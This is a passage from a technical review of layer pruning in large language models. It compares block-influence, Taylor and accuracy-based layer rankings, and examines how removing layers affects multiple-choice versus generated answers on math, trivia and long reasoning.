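The first two sets differ only in layers 20 and 29, and keeping layer 29 instead of layer 20 raised MMLU accuracy by 37.5 points. If each deleted layer caused a fixed loss in accuracy that was never negative, deleting layer 29 would lose at least 37.5 points. But deleting layers in reverse order removed layer 29 and seven others, and the model lost only 4.5 points. Adding up fixed, non-negative losses for each layer therefore can't explain all three results.

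One explanation is that layers 30 and 31 depend on what layer 29 adds and do harm without it. The model did well on MMLU with all three layers or with none of them, and badly with only the last two. Fine-tuning results give this explanation some support. When Lu and colleagues deleted layers using the Taylor ranking and then trained the output matrix and the last three remaining layers, MMLU accuracy rose from 28.6 to 62.8 percent. For the first set, those three layers are 21, 30 and 31. Deleting the layers had evidently not removed the knowledge needed for the exam. The dependence may be specific to this model, since Llama 2 7B lost only 1.4 points on MMLU when Men and colleagues deleted layers 21 to 29 and kept the last two.

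The 30-sample result also weakens the case for reverse order, because Taylor beat it by almost three points with a modest increase in calibration text.

Fine-tuning makes it harder still to trace a score back to individual layers. Llama 3.1 8B with layers 24 to 31 deleted averaged 59.8 percent after training on Dolly, a set of instructions and answers, but 41.7 percent after training on MMLU questions. That 18-point difference is larger than the gap between reverse order and BI. The fine-tuning method also matters. Reverse order led Taylor by 4.7 points after training with LoRA, but by only 1.1 points after training the output matrix and the last three layers. Gromov and colleagues also fine-tune after deleting a block, so their results reflect both how much the model lost and how well it recovered.

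A successful deletion is even weaker evidence about the layers that remain, because the model might do equally well without a different set. Gemma 2 2B averaged 46.4 percent after losing six randomly chosen layers and 47.2 percent after losing six chosen by the perplexity ranking. The layers that the perplexity ranking kept were probably not much more important than those it removed.

Hu, Xu and Zhan (2026), in *Logits-Based Block Pruning with Affine Transformations for Large Language Models*, also object that pruning criteria overlook dependencies between layers and can misjudge individual layers. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that there may be no universal ranking. It compared seven search algorithms and two calibration objectives (the scores a search tries to optimize) in three model families, and different objectives led to qualitatively different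 patterns of deleted layers.

These dependencies are a reason to use rankings only to propose candidates for compression. Reverse order with the last layer, reverse order without it, BI on a long text, and Taylor would give four sets to test after the planned fine-tuning. Learning about layer 29 itself would require deleting it alone, then adding it to and removing it from several different sets while keeping everything else the same.

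## How well input-output similarity predicts the damage from each layer

Testing whether a ranking scores single layers correctly requires comparing each layer's score with the damage from removing that layer alone. Cristian Hinostroza and colleagues made this comparison for BI in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* and concluded that BI predicts that damage poorly. Their evidence is fairly strong against using BI to interpret individual layers, but weaker against using it to prune.

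### A small change that decides the answer

The paper starts with a theorem. Take any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, and any labeled dataset $D$ in which no text appears twice. Then there is a transformer $f$ with at least three layers, one of which, layer $l$, satisfies

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{BI}_i > \varepsilon \text{ for all } i \neq l, \qquad \mathrm{acc}_D(f) = 1, \qquad \mathrm{acc}_D(f_{-l}) = 0$$

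where $f_{-l}$ is the model without layer $l$ and $\mathrm{acc}_D$ is accuracy on $D$. In other words, the layer with the lowest BI can be the one that every correct answer depends on.

The simplest version of the proof uses hidden states with three entries. The model answers A if the first entry is larger than the second and B if it is smaller, and the right answer is always A. With 1 and 100 as the small and large values, the three layers do the following:

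| Layer | Hidden state after the layer | BI | Answer without the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Embedding) | (0, 1, 0) | – | – |
| 0 | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 | A |
| 1 | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 | B |
| 2 | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 | Tie |

Layer 1 writes a 1 into the first entry, and layer 2 multiplies that entry by 101. Without layer 1, the first entry stays at 0, the hidden state ends at (0, 1, 0), and the model answers B. Layer 1 has a tiny BI because layer 0 has already put 100 into the third entry, which has no effect on the answer. A larger value there would make layer 1's BI even smaller.

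The other measures of change also fail in this example. Layer 1's update ratio is 0.01, again the lowest of the three. The opposite error occurs with layer 0, which has a BI of 0.99 even though the model answers correctly without it. Normalization doesn't prevent these errors, because with RMSNorm, a learned gain of about 58 would return layer 2's input to its original scale.

The theorem proves that such a model can exist, but it doesn't show that training often produces one. The general proof gives every text its own token, with an embedding that already contains the label. No real language model works like that, but real models could well have both properties the proof uses. Later layers can amplify a small change, and on a narrow task much of what the other layers compute may not affect the answer.

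### An accuracy-based score

To measure damage directly, Hinostroza and colleagues remove one layer at a time and calculate how much of the model's margin above guessing disappears:

$$R_l = 1 - \frac{\max(A_{-l} - r,\ 0)}{\max(A - r,\ 0)}$$

Here $A$ is the intact model's accuracy, $A_{-l}$ is its accuracy without layer $l$, and $r$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. Suppose the intact model scores 0.60 on four-option questions, where guessing gives 0.25, and removing a layer lowers its accuracy to 0.40. The margin over guessing shrinks from 0.35 to 0.15, so $R_l = 1 - 0.15/0.35 = 0.57$. If removing the layer instead raised accuracy to 0.65, $R_l$ would be −0.14.

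Like accuracy, the score doesn't distinguish between layers whose removal reduces the model to guessing. It is also unstable when the intact model is barely better than chance. If the intact model's accuracy is 0.60, losing one percentage point changes the score by 0.03, but if it is 0.30, the same loss changes the score by 0.20. If the intact model is at or below chance, the score has no meaning.

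### Correlations in three models

The main test covers Pythia, Mistral and the original OLMo, each with 32 layers. Hinostroza and colleagues left out the first two and last two layers and compared BI with the change in accuracy for each of the other 28. They used ten datasets, including web text, code, math problems and multiple-choice tests, for 280 pairs of layer and dataset per model.

The correlation between a layer's BI and the change in accuracy when it was removed was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. A loss of accuracy counts as a negative change, so removing layers with a higher BI tended to do more damage. But the relationship is weak, because a straight-line fit to BI accounts for only about 21 percent of the variation in damage in Pythia, 5 percent in Mistral and 2 percent in OLMo (the squares of the correlations).

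BI also gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8 percent of cases, and the paper classes 53.6 percent of cases as substantial errors. The worst example is layer 16 of OLMo, which has a low BI. Removing it lowers accuracy by an average of 66 percent across the ten datasets. This is presumably a percentage of the margin above chance, since accuracy on a yes-or-no test can't fall that far. On ARC-Challenge, the model without layer 16 does no better than guessing. In Pythia, BI is close to zero for layers 17 to 31, yet removing some of them does significant harm.

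### Why these numbers may be too harsh on BI

Exact agreement is a very strict standard for 28 ranks. A ranking that only swapped each layer with its neighbor would be wrong in 100 percent of cases and still be almost perfect. The 93.8 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is poor, even though it is close to the 96.4 percent expected from a random ranking. The 53.6 percent figure is more informative, but it depends on what counts as "substantial". If the word meant more than five places off, a random ranking would be substantially wrong about 65 percent of the time.

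The true ranks are uncertain too. In the earlier 500-question example, the standard error of a change in accuracy was about 1.1 points. With a margin of 35 points above chance, that is 0.03 on the accuracy-based score. If several layers have scores within 0.03 of each other, their order is partly luck, and no proxy can predict it. On Llama 3 8B, Hinostroza and colleagues found that scores from about 500 samples began to resemble those from 3,000. That was enough to separate the relevant layers from the irrelevant ones, but not to determine every rank.

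Leaving out the end layers also removes the layers that BI ranks correctly. The paper excludes them because they are obviously important and would be outliers. This is reasonable when the question is about the middle layers, since a few outliers can create a correlation by themselves. If 23 layers show no correlation and one more lies five standard deviations above their mean on both BI and damage, the correlation over all 24 is 0.51. For pruning, though, identifying the end layers matters a lot. In *ShortGPT*, BI's advantage over reverse order came mainly from keeping the last few layers.

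BI gives nearly the same scores on every dataset, while the damage differs a lot between datasets. Even a fixed score that perfectly predicted each layer's average damage would therefore miss much of the variation. Hinostroza and colleagues also formatted the text differently for the two measurements. For BI, they joined examples into long sequences or listed all the answer options in the prompt, and for accuracy they scored each example or option separately. This probably matters less, given how little BI changes between datasets.

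These objections don't account for layer 16 of OLMo. A loss of 66 percent is far too large to be noise, yet someone judging the layer by its BI would conclude that it does very little.

### Damage differs between datasets

Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowers accuracy by about 41 percent on MathInstruct, a set of math problems, but by about 1 percent on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raises accuracy by about 25 percent on MathInstruct but lowers it by about 6 percent on CodeAlpaca.

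BI shows none of this. An earlier study, *What Matters in Transformers*, had used BI to argue that the same layers are unimportant whatever the task. Hinostroza and colleagues reproduced its nearly uniform BI maps, but their own accuracy-based scores varied much more from one dataset to another. With both scores on the same scale, the accuracy-based score varied more across datasets in all 32 layers of Pythia and in most layers of Mistral and OLMo. Some of this extra variance must be sampling noise, since BI averages over many tokens and accuracy depends on a limited number of answers. But noise can't plausibly explain the difference between 41 percent and 1 percent.

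### Pruning with the accuracy-based score

The paper then revisits an experiment by Gromov and colleagues, who had pruned layers by angular distance and found that scores on HellaSwag and GSM8K fell immediately while MMLU scores held up. Hinostroza and colleagues saw similar trends when they applied the original method to Llama 3 8B. When they used the accuracy-based score instead, HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75 percent after 22 percent of the layers were removed, compared with 79 percent for the intact model. The GSM8K score fell little after two layers were removed.

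The two methods differ in more than how they measure a layer's importance. Gromov and colleagues remove one block of consecutive layers, while the new method can remove layers from anywhere, measures the remaining layers again after each removal, and uses training questions from the same test. When Hinostroza and colleagues also removed layers one at a time by cosine similarity, HellaSwag accuracy fell less abruptly. In a separate pruning experiment, they removed a quarter of the layers, recomputing both scores after each removal. HellaSwag accuracy was only 2 points higher with the accuracy-based score than with cosine similarity (71.5 against 69.5 percent).

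The averages over eight multiple-choice tests show where the advantage comes from. Llama 3 8B averages 70.0 percent with all its layers, and these are the results with a quarter of them removed:

| Text used to rank the layers | Ranked again after each removal? | BI | Accuracy-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions from the same test | No | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| Training questions from the same test | Yes | 59.5% | 67.5% |
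| Training questions from all eight tests | Yes | 60.1% | 65.0% |
| C4, a collection of web text | Yes | 59.7% | 50.2% |

The first row is the most surprising because it uses the measured damage from removing each layer alone, which BI is supposed to approximate, yet gains only 0.7 points over BI. So even a perfect proxy for single-layer damage would hardly have improved these pruned models. Nearly all of the gain comes from measuring again after each removal. In Mistral, for example, layer 17 became highly relevant for MathInstruct once later layers were gone. Recomputing BI can't reveal this kind of change, because removing a layer changes only the inputs of the layers after it.

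In the last row, rankings based on next-token accuracy on C4 did much worse than BI on the eight tests, which shows the risk of measuring accuracy on the wrong text. Three other measures, which compare the model's final output with and without a layer, averaged between 57.4 and 59.5 percent in the setting of the second row, no better than BI. Pruning a quarter of the model with these three measures took almost five hours on average, compared with 4.6 hours for the accuracy-based score and about nine minutes for BI.

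Fine-tuning after pruning reduces the difference further. With a quarter of the layers removed, the fine-tuned models kept 60.5 percent of the possible margin above chance with the accuracy-based score and 59.6 percent with BI. With half the layers removed, they kept 42.2 and 31.2 percent. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Hinostroza and colleagues used the test questions to choose the best training epoch. Someone who plans to remove a quarter of a model's layers and then fine-tune it may reasonably prefer the nine-minute method.

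### Measuring the angle at the output

If BI fails because later layers amplify small changes, one remedy is to take the amplification into account. Lemoi, Tripathy and colleagues (2026), in *Output-Aware Block Influence*, do this with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the lens is a matrix $J_l$ that estimates how a small change in the hidden state there affects the final hidden state, averaged over a large sample of text. They multiply the layer's input and output by this matrix before computing the cosine:

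$$\text{J-BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\cos(J_l h_l,\ J_l h_{l+1})\bigr]$$

If we ignore normalization, $J_1$ in the three-layer example multiplies the first entry by 101 and leaves the others unchanged. Layer 1's input stays at (0, 1, 100), its output becomes (101, 1, 100), and its score rises from 0.00005 to 0.30. That is still the lowest score of the three layers, because the score also counts the irrelevant third entry. A second version of the score maps the hidden states to the model's final scores for each answer, which don't depend on the third entry. It gives layer 0 a score of 0 and layer 1 a score of 0.99.

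In real models, the version that stops at the final hidden state was more reliable on accuracy. These are its results with eight layers removed and no fine-tuning:

| Model | Accuracy: intact | BI | J-BI | Perplexity: intact | BI | J-BI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 58.1% | 38.2% | 44.7% | 13.2 | 202 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7% | 30.9% | 37.9% | 8.8 | 4,204 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.0% | 31.3% | 50.6% | 33.4 | 1.58 million | 72.5 |

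Input-output similarity predicts damage poorly, most clearly in Gemma. When Lemoi and colleagues removed Gemma's layers one at a time, removing a layer from the middle, roughly layers 20 to 28, raised perplexity by up to 20 times. Some of these layers had BI scores that marked them for removal because their inputs and outputs are so similar. In Qwen and Llama, the two scores agreed on three quarters of the layers to remove. The cause in Gemma is uncertain. Lemoi and colleagues suggest its attention design, in which only every sixth layer attends to the whole text, but their evidence comes from only one such model.

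The angle between a layer's input and output seems essential for predicting the damage from removing that layer. When layers were ranked instead by the size of the update after multiplying by $J_l$, removing eight of them raised perplexity to 52,330 in Qwen and 21,163 in Llama. The removed layers were mostly shallow. One likely reason is that this ranking, like plain update length, is biased against shallow layers.

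As noted earlier, Lu and colleagues' BI calculation deleted layers 2 to 9 of Llama 3.1 8B. Lemoi and colleagues' calculation chose deep layers in the same model, so an unusual property of the model is unlikely to explain Lu and colleagues' result. The remaining explanations are the short calibration texts or an error in the implementation.

### Tests of the other measures

No one seems to have published a reply to Hinostroza and colleagues, and similar tests of other measures are scarce. Men and colleagues had earlier plotted BI beside the perplexity after removing each layer and reported a positive correlation. This is consistent with the later result, since the correlations in Pythia, Mistral and OLMo also go in the expected direction.

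The closest test of the update ratio is in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, which compares the ratio with the average loss of accuracy on MMLU and ARC-Challenge in two small models that combine attention with other ways of moving information between tokens. The correlation was 0.55 in Qwen3.5 0.8B and 0.27 in Falcon-H1 0.5B. The Qwen correlation may depend heavily on layer 0, which had an update ratio of 1.98 and did the second-most damage when removed. The other layers had average ratios between 0.5 and 0.6. In Falcon, the ratio describes a whole layer, but the researchers removed only part of a layer at a time, which could weaken the correlation.

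Relative magnitude has been tested only indirectly. *BlockPruner* (2024) used it and BI to choose what to remove at each step. Both sometimes matched perplexity-based selection when little was removed, but they did much worse than it when more was removed.

No one appears to have published a layer-by-layer comparison of hidden-state norm with the damage from removing each layer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, recommends magnitude measures only for a first screening, because a later layer may cancel a large activation. A proper test would have to separate the effect of the norm from that of layer position, since the two often rank layers in the same order.

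## How the ranking changes with the task and the form of the test

Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing a layer can do a lot of damage on one dataset and almost none on another. The damage can also change with the form of the answer, even when the questions stay the same. A layer that looks expendable on a multiple-choice test may be necessary for writing out a correct solution.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

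In likelihood scoring, researchers supply the possible answers. The model reads the question followed by each option in turn, and the option with the highest probability counts as its choice:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_j \sum_t \log p(y_{j,t} \mid x,\, y_{j,<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_{j,t}$ is token $t$ of option $j$. In a generation test, the model writes its own answer one token at a time, and a program or a second model checks the result.

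The important difference between likelihood scoring and generation is whether the model's predictions become part of its input. In likelihood scoring, the input contains the option's tokens whatever the model predicts, so a bad prediction at one token doesn't affect the text that follows. In generation, every token the model picks is added to the input, so a bad pick can affect later predictions.

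Suppose each token the model writes has a small chance $e$ of containing an error that ruins the final answer. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$:

| Chance of a fatal error per token | 1 token | 200 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 98.0% | 60.7% |
| 0.05% | 99.95% | 90.5% | 8.2% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 36.7% | about 0% |

If removing a layer raises the per-token error rate from 0.01 to 0.05 percent, accuracy on one-token answers falls by 0.04 percentage points, which no ordinary test could detect. Accuracy falls by 7.5 points on 200-token solutions and by more than 52 points on 5,000-token ones. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. Real models correct some mistakes, but an early mistake can also make later ones more likely.

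Men and colleagues' pruned Llama 2 models, which kept most of their multiple-choice scores but almost none of their GSM8K scores, fit this pattern. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, found the same split in Mistral 7B when they removed sublayers:

| Removed | Average of five multiple-choice tests | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.3% | 48.4% |
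| 8 attention sublayers | 69.8% | 36.2% |
| 8 MLPs | 64.3% | 0.0% |

In a Qwen model without eight of its attention sublayers, the output stayed closest to the intact model's at the first generated token and then diverged. This is what we would expect if errors accumulate. He and colleagues also blame the softmax, which can turn small changes in the scores into large changes in the probabilities. If pruning changes the score of token $i$ by $\Delta z_i$, the divergence between the old and new distributions is approximately

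$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{i \sim p}(\Delta z_i)}{2T^2}$$

where $T$ is the sampling temperature. The softmax can't explain the split by itself, because likelihood scoring uses it too. But likelihood scoring only compares a few options, and their order can survive a large change in the rest of the distribution.

### The same questions in both forms

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tested this directly by asking the same questions in both forms. They set half of Qwen3 8B's individual weights to zero instead of removing layers, so their test design applies to layer rankings but their numbers don't. They started with questions that the intact model answered correctly in both forms. After pruning, the model could still choose the right answer but could no longer write it for 12 percent of these questions in English, 39 percent in Swahili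 and 50 percent in Bengali.

When asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". In the pruned model, the first token of the correct answer had fallen only to third place, and the model still picked the correct option from a list. Across all such questions, the median rank of the correct answer's first token was 3.5. The multiple-choice version may not include the answer that the pruned model would have written.

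Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the main layer-by-layer comparison in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*. They removed each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in turn and measured MMLU accuracy in three ways, two based on likelihood and one on generation. Only the first few layers were critical under both likelihood measures, but with generation, removing middle and deep layers also substantially reduced accuracy.

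The models and questions were the same, so the form of the test must account for the difference. It's less clear how much of the new damage is lost knowledge or reasoning. A written answer has to be in a format that the grading program recognizes, so rambling output can fail even if the model retains the knowledge needed to answer.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, offer an explanation for why deep layers look unimportant in likelihood tests. They applied the model's final normalization and output matrix to the hidden state after every layer and compared the correct option's score with that of the highest-scoring wrong option. In Llama 3 8B, the correct option took the lead on average at layer 18 of 32. Removing layers after that point reduced the lead but usually didn't reverse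 it. When they also removed earlier layers, the correct option never took the lead.

In Qwen3 4B, the lead changed only at layer 30 of 36, and the model could lose fewer layers before its accuracy collapsed. Shi and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between the depth at which the lead changes and the share of layers a model can lose. But they tested only three models, so the correlation may mostly reflect differences between those three.

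### Retrieval, knowledge and reasoning

Song and colleagues also compared tasks, including a retrieval task, in which the model has to find the value that belongs to a given key, and MathQA, a set of multiple-choice math problems.

| Task | Form of test | Model | Most damaging layers to remove | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value retrieval | Likelihood | Llama 3.1 8B | First few | 80 points |
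| Key-value retrieval | Likelihood | LLaMA 1 7B | First two, then 8 and 10 | 60 points |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | Likelihood | Llama 3.1 8B | First few | 30 points |
| MathQA | Likelihood | Llama 3.1 8B | Early, extending into the middle | 6 points |
| GSM8K | Generation | Qwen3 8B | 6, 23 and 35 | More than 50 points |

They conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. But they tested knowledge and retrieval by likelihood and reasoning by generation, so the difference could come from the task or the scoring method. MathQA is the most useful row for separating the two because it is a math task scored by likelihood. Damage on MathQA extended into the middle layers, which suggests that the task matters too, but the losses were small.

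On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate when the prompt included the relevant facts. With those facts, its accuracy also fell less when a layer was removed, especially a middle or deep one.

Some of the damage came from a few attention heads. In layer 35 of Qwen3 8B, removing a single head usually had little effect, but removing certain heads individually lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points. Song and colleagues call these "reasoning heads". But layer 35 is the last layer, so these heads affect each prediction directly, and removing them might damage any kind of written answer. Testing the same heads on written answers that need no reasoning would help show whether the damage is specific to reasoning.

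Results for distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, complicate the conclusion that written math depends on deep layers. On GSM8K, a Llama 3.1 8B distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than the original and slightly more robust to losing deep layers. In both versions, though, removing shallow and middle layers caused the largest losses, 60 points or more. For Llama, written math therefore seems to depend more on the layers up to the middle than on the deep ones.

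### Critical layers for mathematics

*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compares tasks without also changing the form of the test, because its models write out every answer. It tests Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen2.5 7B (28 layers), each as a base model and in three versions with further training: one tuned to follow instructions, one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

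They removed one layer at a time by setting all its attention and MLP weights to zero. Their formula for a zeroed layer includes a normalization step, but the residual stream bypasses that step in pre-norm models like these, so zeroing a layer is the same as skipping it.

The tests were 1,000 problems from GSM8K, the 500 harder problems of MATH500, and 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA. On the math tests, the critical layers were layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama, and removing any one of them cut accuracy by 60 to 80 percent. The same layers stood out at all five difficulty levels of MATH500. No layer stood out this way on TriviaQA, where the largest losses were 10 to 30 percent. Those figures presumably leave out the first layers, since neither model could produce coherent text without them.

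Two differences between the tests may exaggerate this contrast. Trivia answers can be much shorter than math solutions, so errors have less chance to accumulate. Trivia grading was also more lenient, because an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it.

But the mistakes suggest that the critical layers do something specific to math. In one problem, the models had to calculate how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen set up the problem correctly and wrote fluent text, but calculated 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama calculated 20/8 as 4 instead of 2.5. Both errors are in arithmetic rather than planning, so "mathematical reasoning" may be too broad a name for what these layers do.

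*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tests Llama separately on 200 arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, checking whether the correct digit has the highest probability of the ten digits. Removing layers near the middle greatly reduced accuracy, even though each answer was a single token. Errors that accumulate over many tokens therefore can't fully explain the damage on GSM8K.

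Removing a layer does not always harm long answers. When Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers, scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a programming test, dropped sharply for certain layers. Scores on XSUM, a news summarization test, stayed fairly stable except at layers whose removal disrupted the text in general. One wrong number or missing bracket can ruin a calculation or a program, while a summary can be worded in many acceptable ways.

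### Why the same layers stay critical after further training

Nepal and colleagues found the same critical layers in the base models and in almost all the versions with further training. They think this is because pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, builds the computations that math requires, and later training refines how the model uses them.

The researchers suggest that the critical layers combine information from different kinds of tokens, such as numbers and operators, but their evidence is thin. They grouped the hidden states of a long prompt's tokens into 50 clusters at each layer and compared these with the clusters after the first layer. The clusters changed most around layers 20 to 25 in Qwen and 13 to 18 in Llama, which include the critical layers. On trivia questions, the clusters hardly changed. The researchers used only one prompt for each task and describe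 the analysis as exploratory.

The layer-swapping experiments by Song and colleagues give the explanation better support. They replaced the matrix that produces the attention output in the distilled Llama with the original model's version, one layer at a time. This lowered the GSM8K score by at most 6 points, whereas removing a whole layer could lower it by 60. The two versions of the matrix must therefore do nearly the same job. Small differences can still add up, since replacing the matrix in the first few layers at once lowered the score by up to 40 points.

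Other layers can take over some of the critical layers' work when training requires it. Shrestha and colleagues removed eight layers from Llama 3.1 8B, which lowered its GSM8K score from 79.3 to 0.9 percent. They then trained all the remaining weights on the intact model's solutions to similar problems, and the score rose to 51.5 percent. Ordinary post-training doesn't require this shift, because the critical layers are still present and working.

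### Long reasoning and fine-tuned models

In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from s1.1 7B, a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained to reason at length, and tested it on AIME24, a set of 30 competition math problems. They found that almost every layer mattered, not just a few critical ones. The longer solutions may explain this, because a small increase in the error rate that hardly shows on GSM8K can ruin a solution thousands of tokens long. But each AIME24 problem is worth 3.3 points, so the results for individual layers are noisy.

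Pruned models also tend to repeat themselves. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as a loop if it repeated any sequence of 30 words or tokens at least ten times. In Qwen3 8B, removing one layer chosen by BI raised the share of looping answers from 10 percent to 40 percent, and removing two raised it to 100 percent. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated these loops but did not restore the lost accuracy.

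Shrestha and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning restores in models that had lost about a quarter of their layers. They trained the pruned models on answers that the intact models had written. The table shows the average share of the original score that remained on seven multiple-choice tests and four generation tests:

| Model | BI, multiple choice | BI, generation | Reverse order, multiple choice | Reverse order, generation |
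|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.9% | 45.5% | 83.4% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 63.4% | 89.5% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.5% | 46.8% | 66.8% | 26.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 82.1% | 42.1% | 85.0% | 47.9% |

For Llama, the two rankings look equally good on multiple choice, but BI leads by 27 points on generation. Much of this gap comes from XSUM, where the model pruned by BI kept 75 percent of its score and the one pruned in reverse order kept 3 percent. Without XSUM, BI still leads by 59 to 48 percent. For Mistral, reverse order does better on both multiple choice and generation.

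### Testing whether a layer is unimportant

Before calling a layer unimportant, we should test the model with and without it on at least these tasks:

1. Next-token prediction on ordinary text, measured by average loss.
2. A set of factual questions in both forms, with the same questions as multiple choice and as written answers.
3. Written solutions to math problems, plus code if the model will write code.
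4. Reasoning over thousands of tokens, if people will use the model that way.

For the written tests, it helps to count wrong answers separately from answers that never finish or that the grader can't read, because accuracy alone can make unfinished answers look like a loss of ability. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show this in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, although they removed individual weights rather than layers. They tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on math problems it had solved before pruning. When they raised the share of removed weights from 50 to 60 percent, unfinished answers rose from 3.8 to 16.8 percent, while finished but wrong ones rose only from 4.5 to 5.4 percent. About 41 percent of the unfinished answers at the higher level already contained the correct result.

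The number of questions depends on how large a loss we want to rule out. If a share $q$ of answers changes from right to wrong or back, and the two kinds of change are about equally common, a 95 percent margin of error of $m$ requires roughly

$$n \approx q \left(\frac{1.96}{m}\right)^2$$

| Share of answers that change | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
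| 6% | 90 questions | 580 questions | 2,300 questions |
| 20% | 310 questions | 1,900 questions | 7,700 questions |

With 30 questions and 20 percent of answers changing, the margin of error is 16 points. A test as small as AIME24 can therefore reveal a collapse in accuracy but can't show that a layer is unimportant. Sampling several answers to each question reduces the error from randomness in the answers, but not the risk that the 30 problems are unrepresentative.

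A sensible compromise is to screen every layer on a few hundred questions, then retest the layers that appear unimportant on about 2,000 new questions. The retest needs new questions because, among 32 layers with no real effect, one or two will fall outside the 95 percent margin by chance. Nepal and colleagues needed 4 to 11 hours on one A100 GPU to test every layer of one model on up to 1,000 questions.

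If a layer's rank changes between two samples of similar questions, the cause is probably noise, which using more questions would reduce. If the layer consistently ranks low on multiple choice but high on written answers to the same questions, it probably matters for producing the answer or for its format, and reading some of the answers should show which. If its rank changes between trivia and math while the form and grading stay the same, that suggests the layer does something specific to one of them. The results for layers 6, 23 and 35 of Qwen3 8B were stable, since Song and colleagues found large GSM8K losses there whether the prompt contained one worked example or four.

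Rankings that take little compute need a similar check, because they can change with the text used to compute them. When Wang and colleagues computed BI for Qwen3 8B, the three lowest-ranked layers were 20, 17 and 21 on books but 2, 3 and 1 on competition math. In Llama 3.1 8B, though, the ten lowest-ranked layers all came from layers 19 to 29 on every text they tried.

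## Why later layers change the hidden state less

In most models that researchers have measured, the update ratio and BI are lower in deep layers than in shallow ones, except in the last few layers. The deep layers may have learned to do less, but the residual stream also has a larger norm by the time it reaches them, so an update of the same size changes it less. To interpret the decline, we first need to know how much of it comes from a layer's position alone.

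### A model in which all layers are alike

Take again the baseline in which every layer adds an update of the same length, here 1, at right angles to the others. Ignoring the embedding, this gives:

$$\lVert h_l \rVert \approx \sqrt{l}, \qquad \frac{\lVert u_l \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}$$

| Layer $l$ | Length of its input | Update ratio | Angle of the turn | BI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
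| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 45° | 0.293 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 27° | 0.106 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.20 | 11° | 0.019 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.13 | 7° | 0.008 |

BI falls by more than 80 percent between layers 4 and 25, although the layers differ only in their order. If the model has 32 layers, each update contributes 1/32 of the squared length of the final hidden state. Reordering the updates would not change the final hidden state, but BI would still rank the layers by position.

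It therefore makes sense to compare a measured curve with $1/\sqrt{l}$ before interpreting it, for example by multiplying each ratio by $\sqrt{l}$. Ratios of 0.5 at layer 4 and 0.2 at layer 25 both give 1, so position explains the whole decline. A ratio of 0.3 at layer 25 would give 1.5, which would suggest that layer 25's update is longer than layer 4's despite the lower ratio. This check is rough because real embeddings have a length of their own and real updates are correlated.

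Correlation between updates can make the decline much steeper. If all the updates pointed the same way, the norm would grow in proportion to $l$, and the ratio would be 0.25 at layer 4 and 0.04 at layer 25. Figliolia and Millidge expect something like this early in training, when the layers' outputs point in roughly the same direction as the embedding.

### How training can offset the decline

The update ratio stays constant only if the updates grow as fast as the stream. If each update is perpendicular to the stream, the updates must become about 1.9 times as long over 32 layers to keep the ratio at 0.2, and about 35 times as long to keep it at 0.5.

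*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a reason to expect updates to grow somewhat with depth. A layer can overwrite what the stream contains only if its update is about as long as the stream, which has a length of about $\sqrt{l}$ in the baseline. The paper suggests that the learned normalization gains supply most of the extra length, because regularization keeps the weights small. In GPT2-XL, updates grew at about the same rate as the stream through most of the layers.

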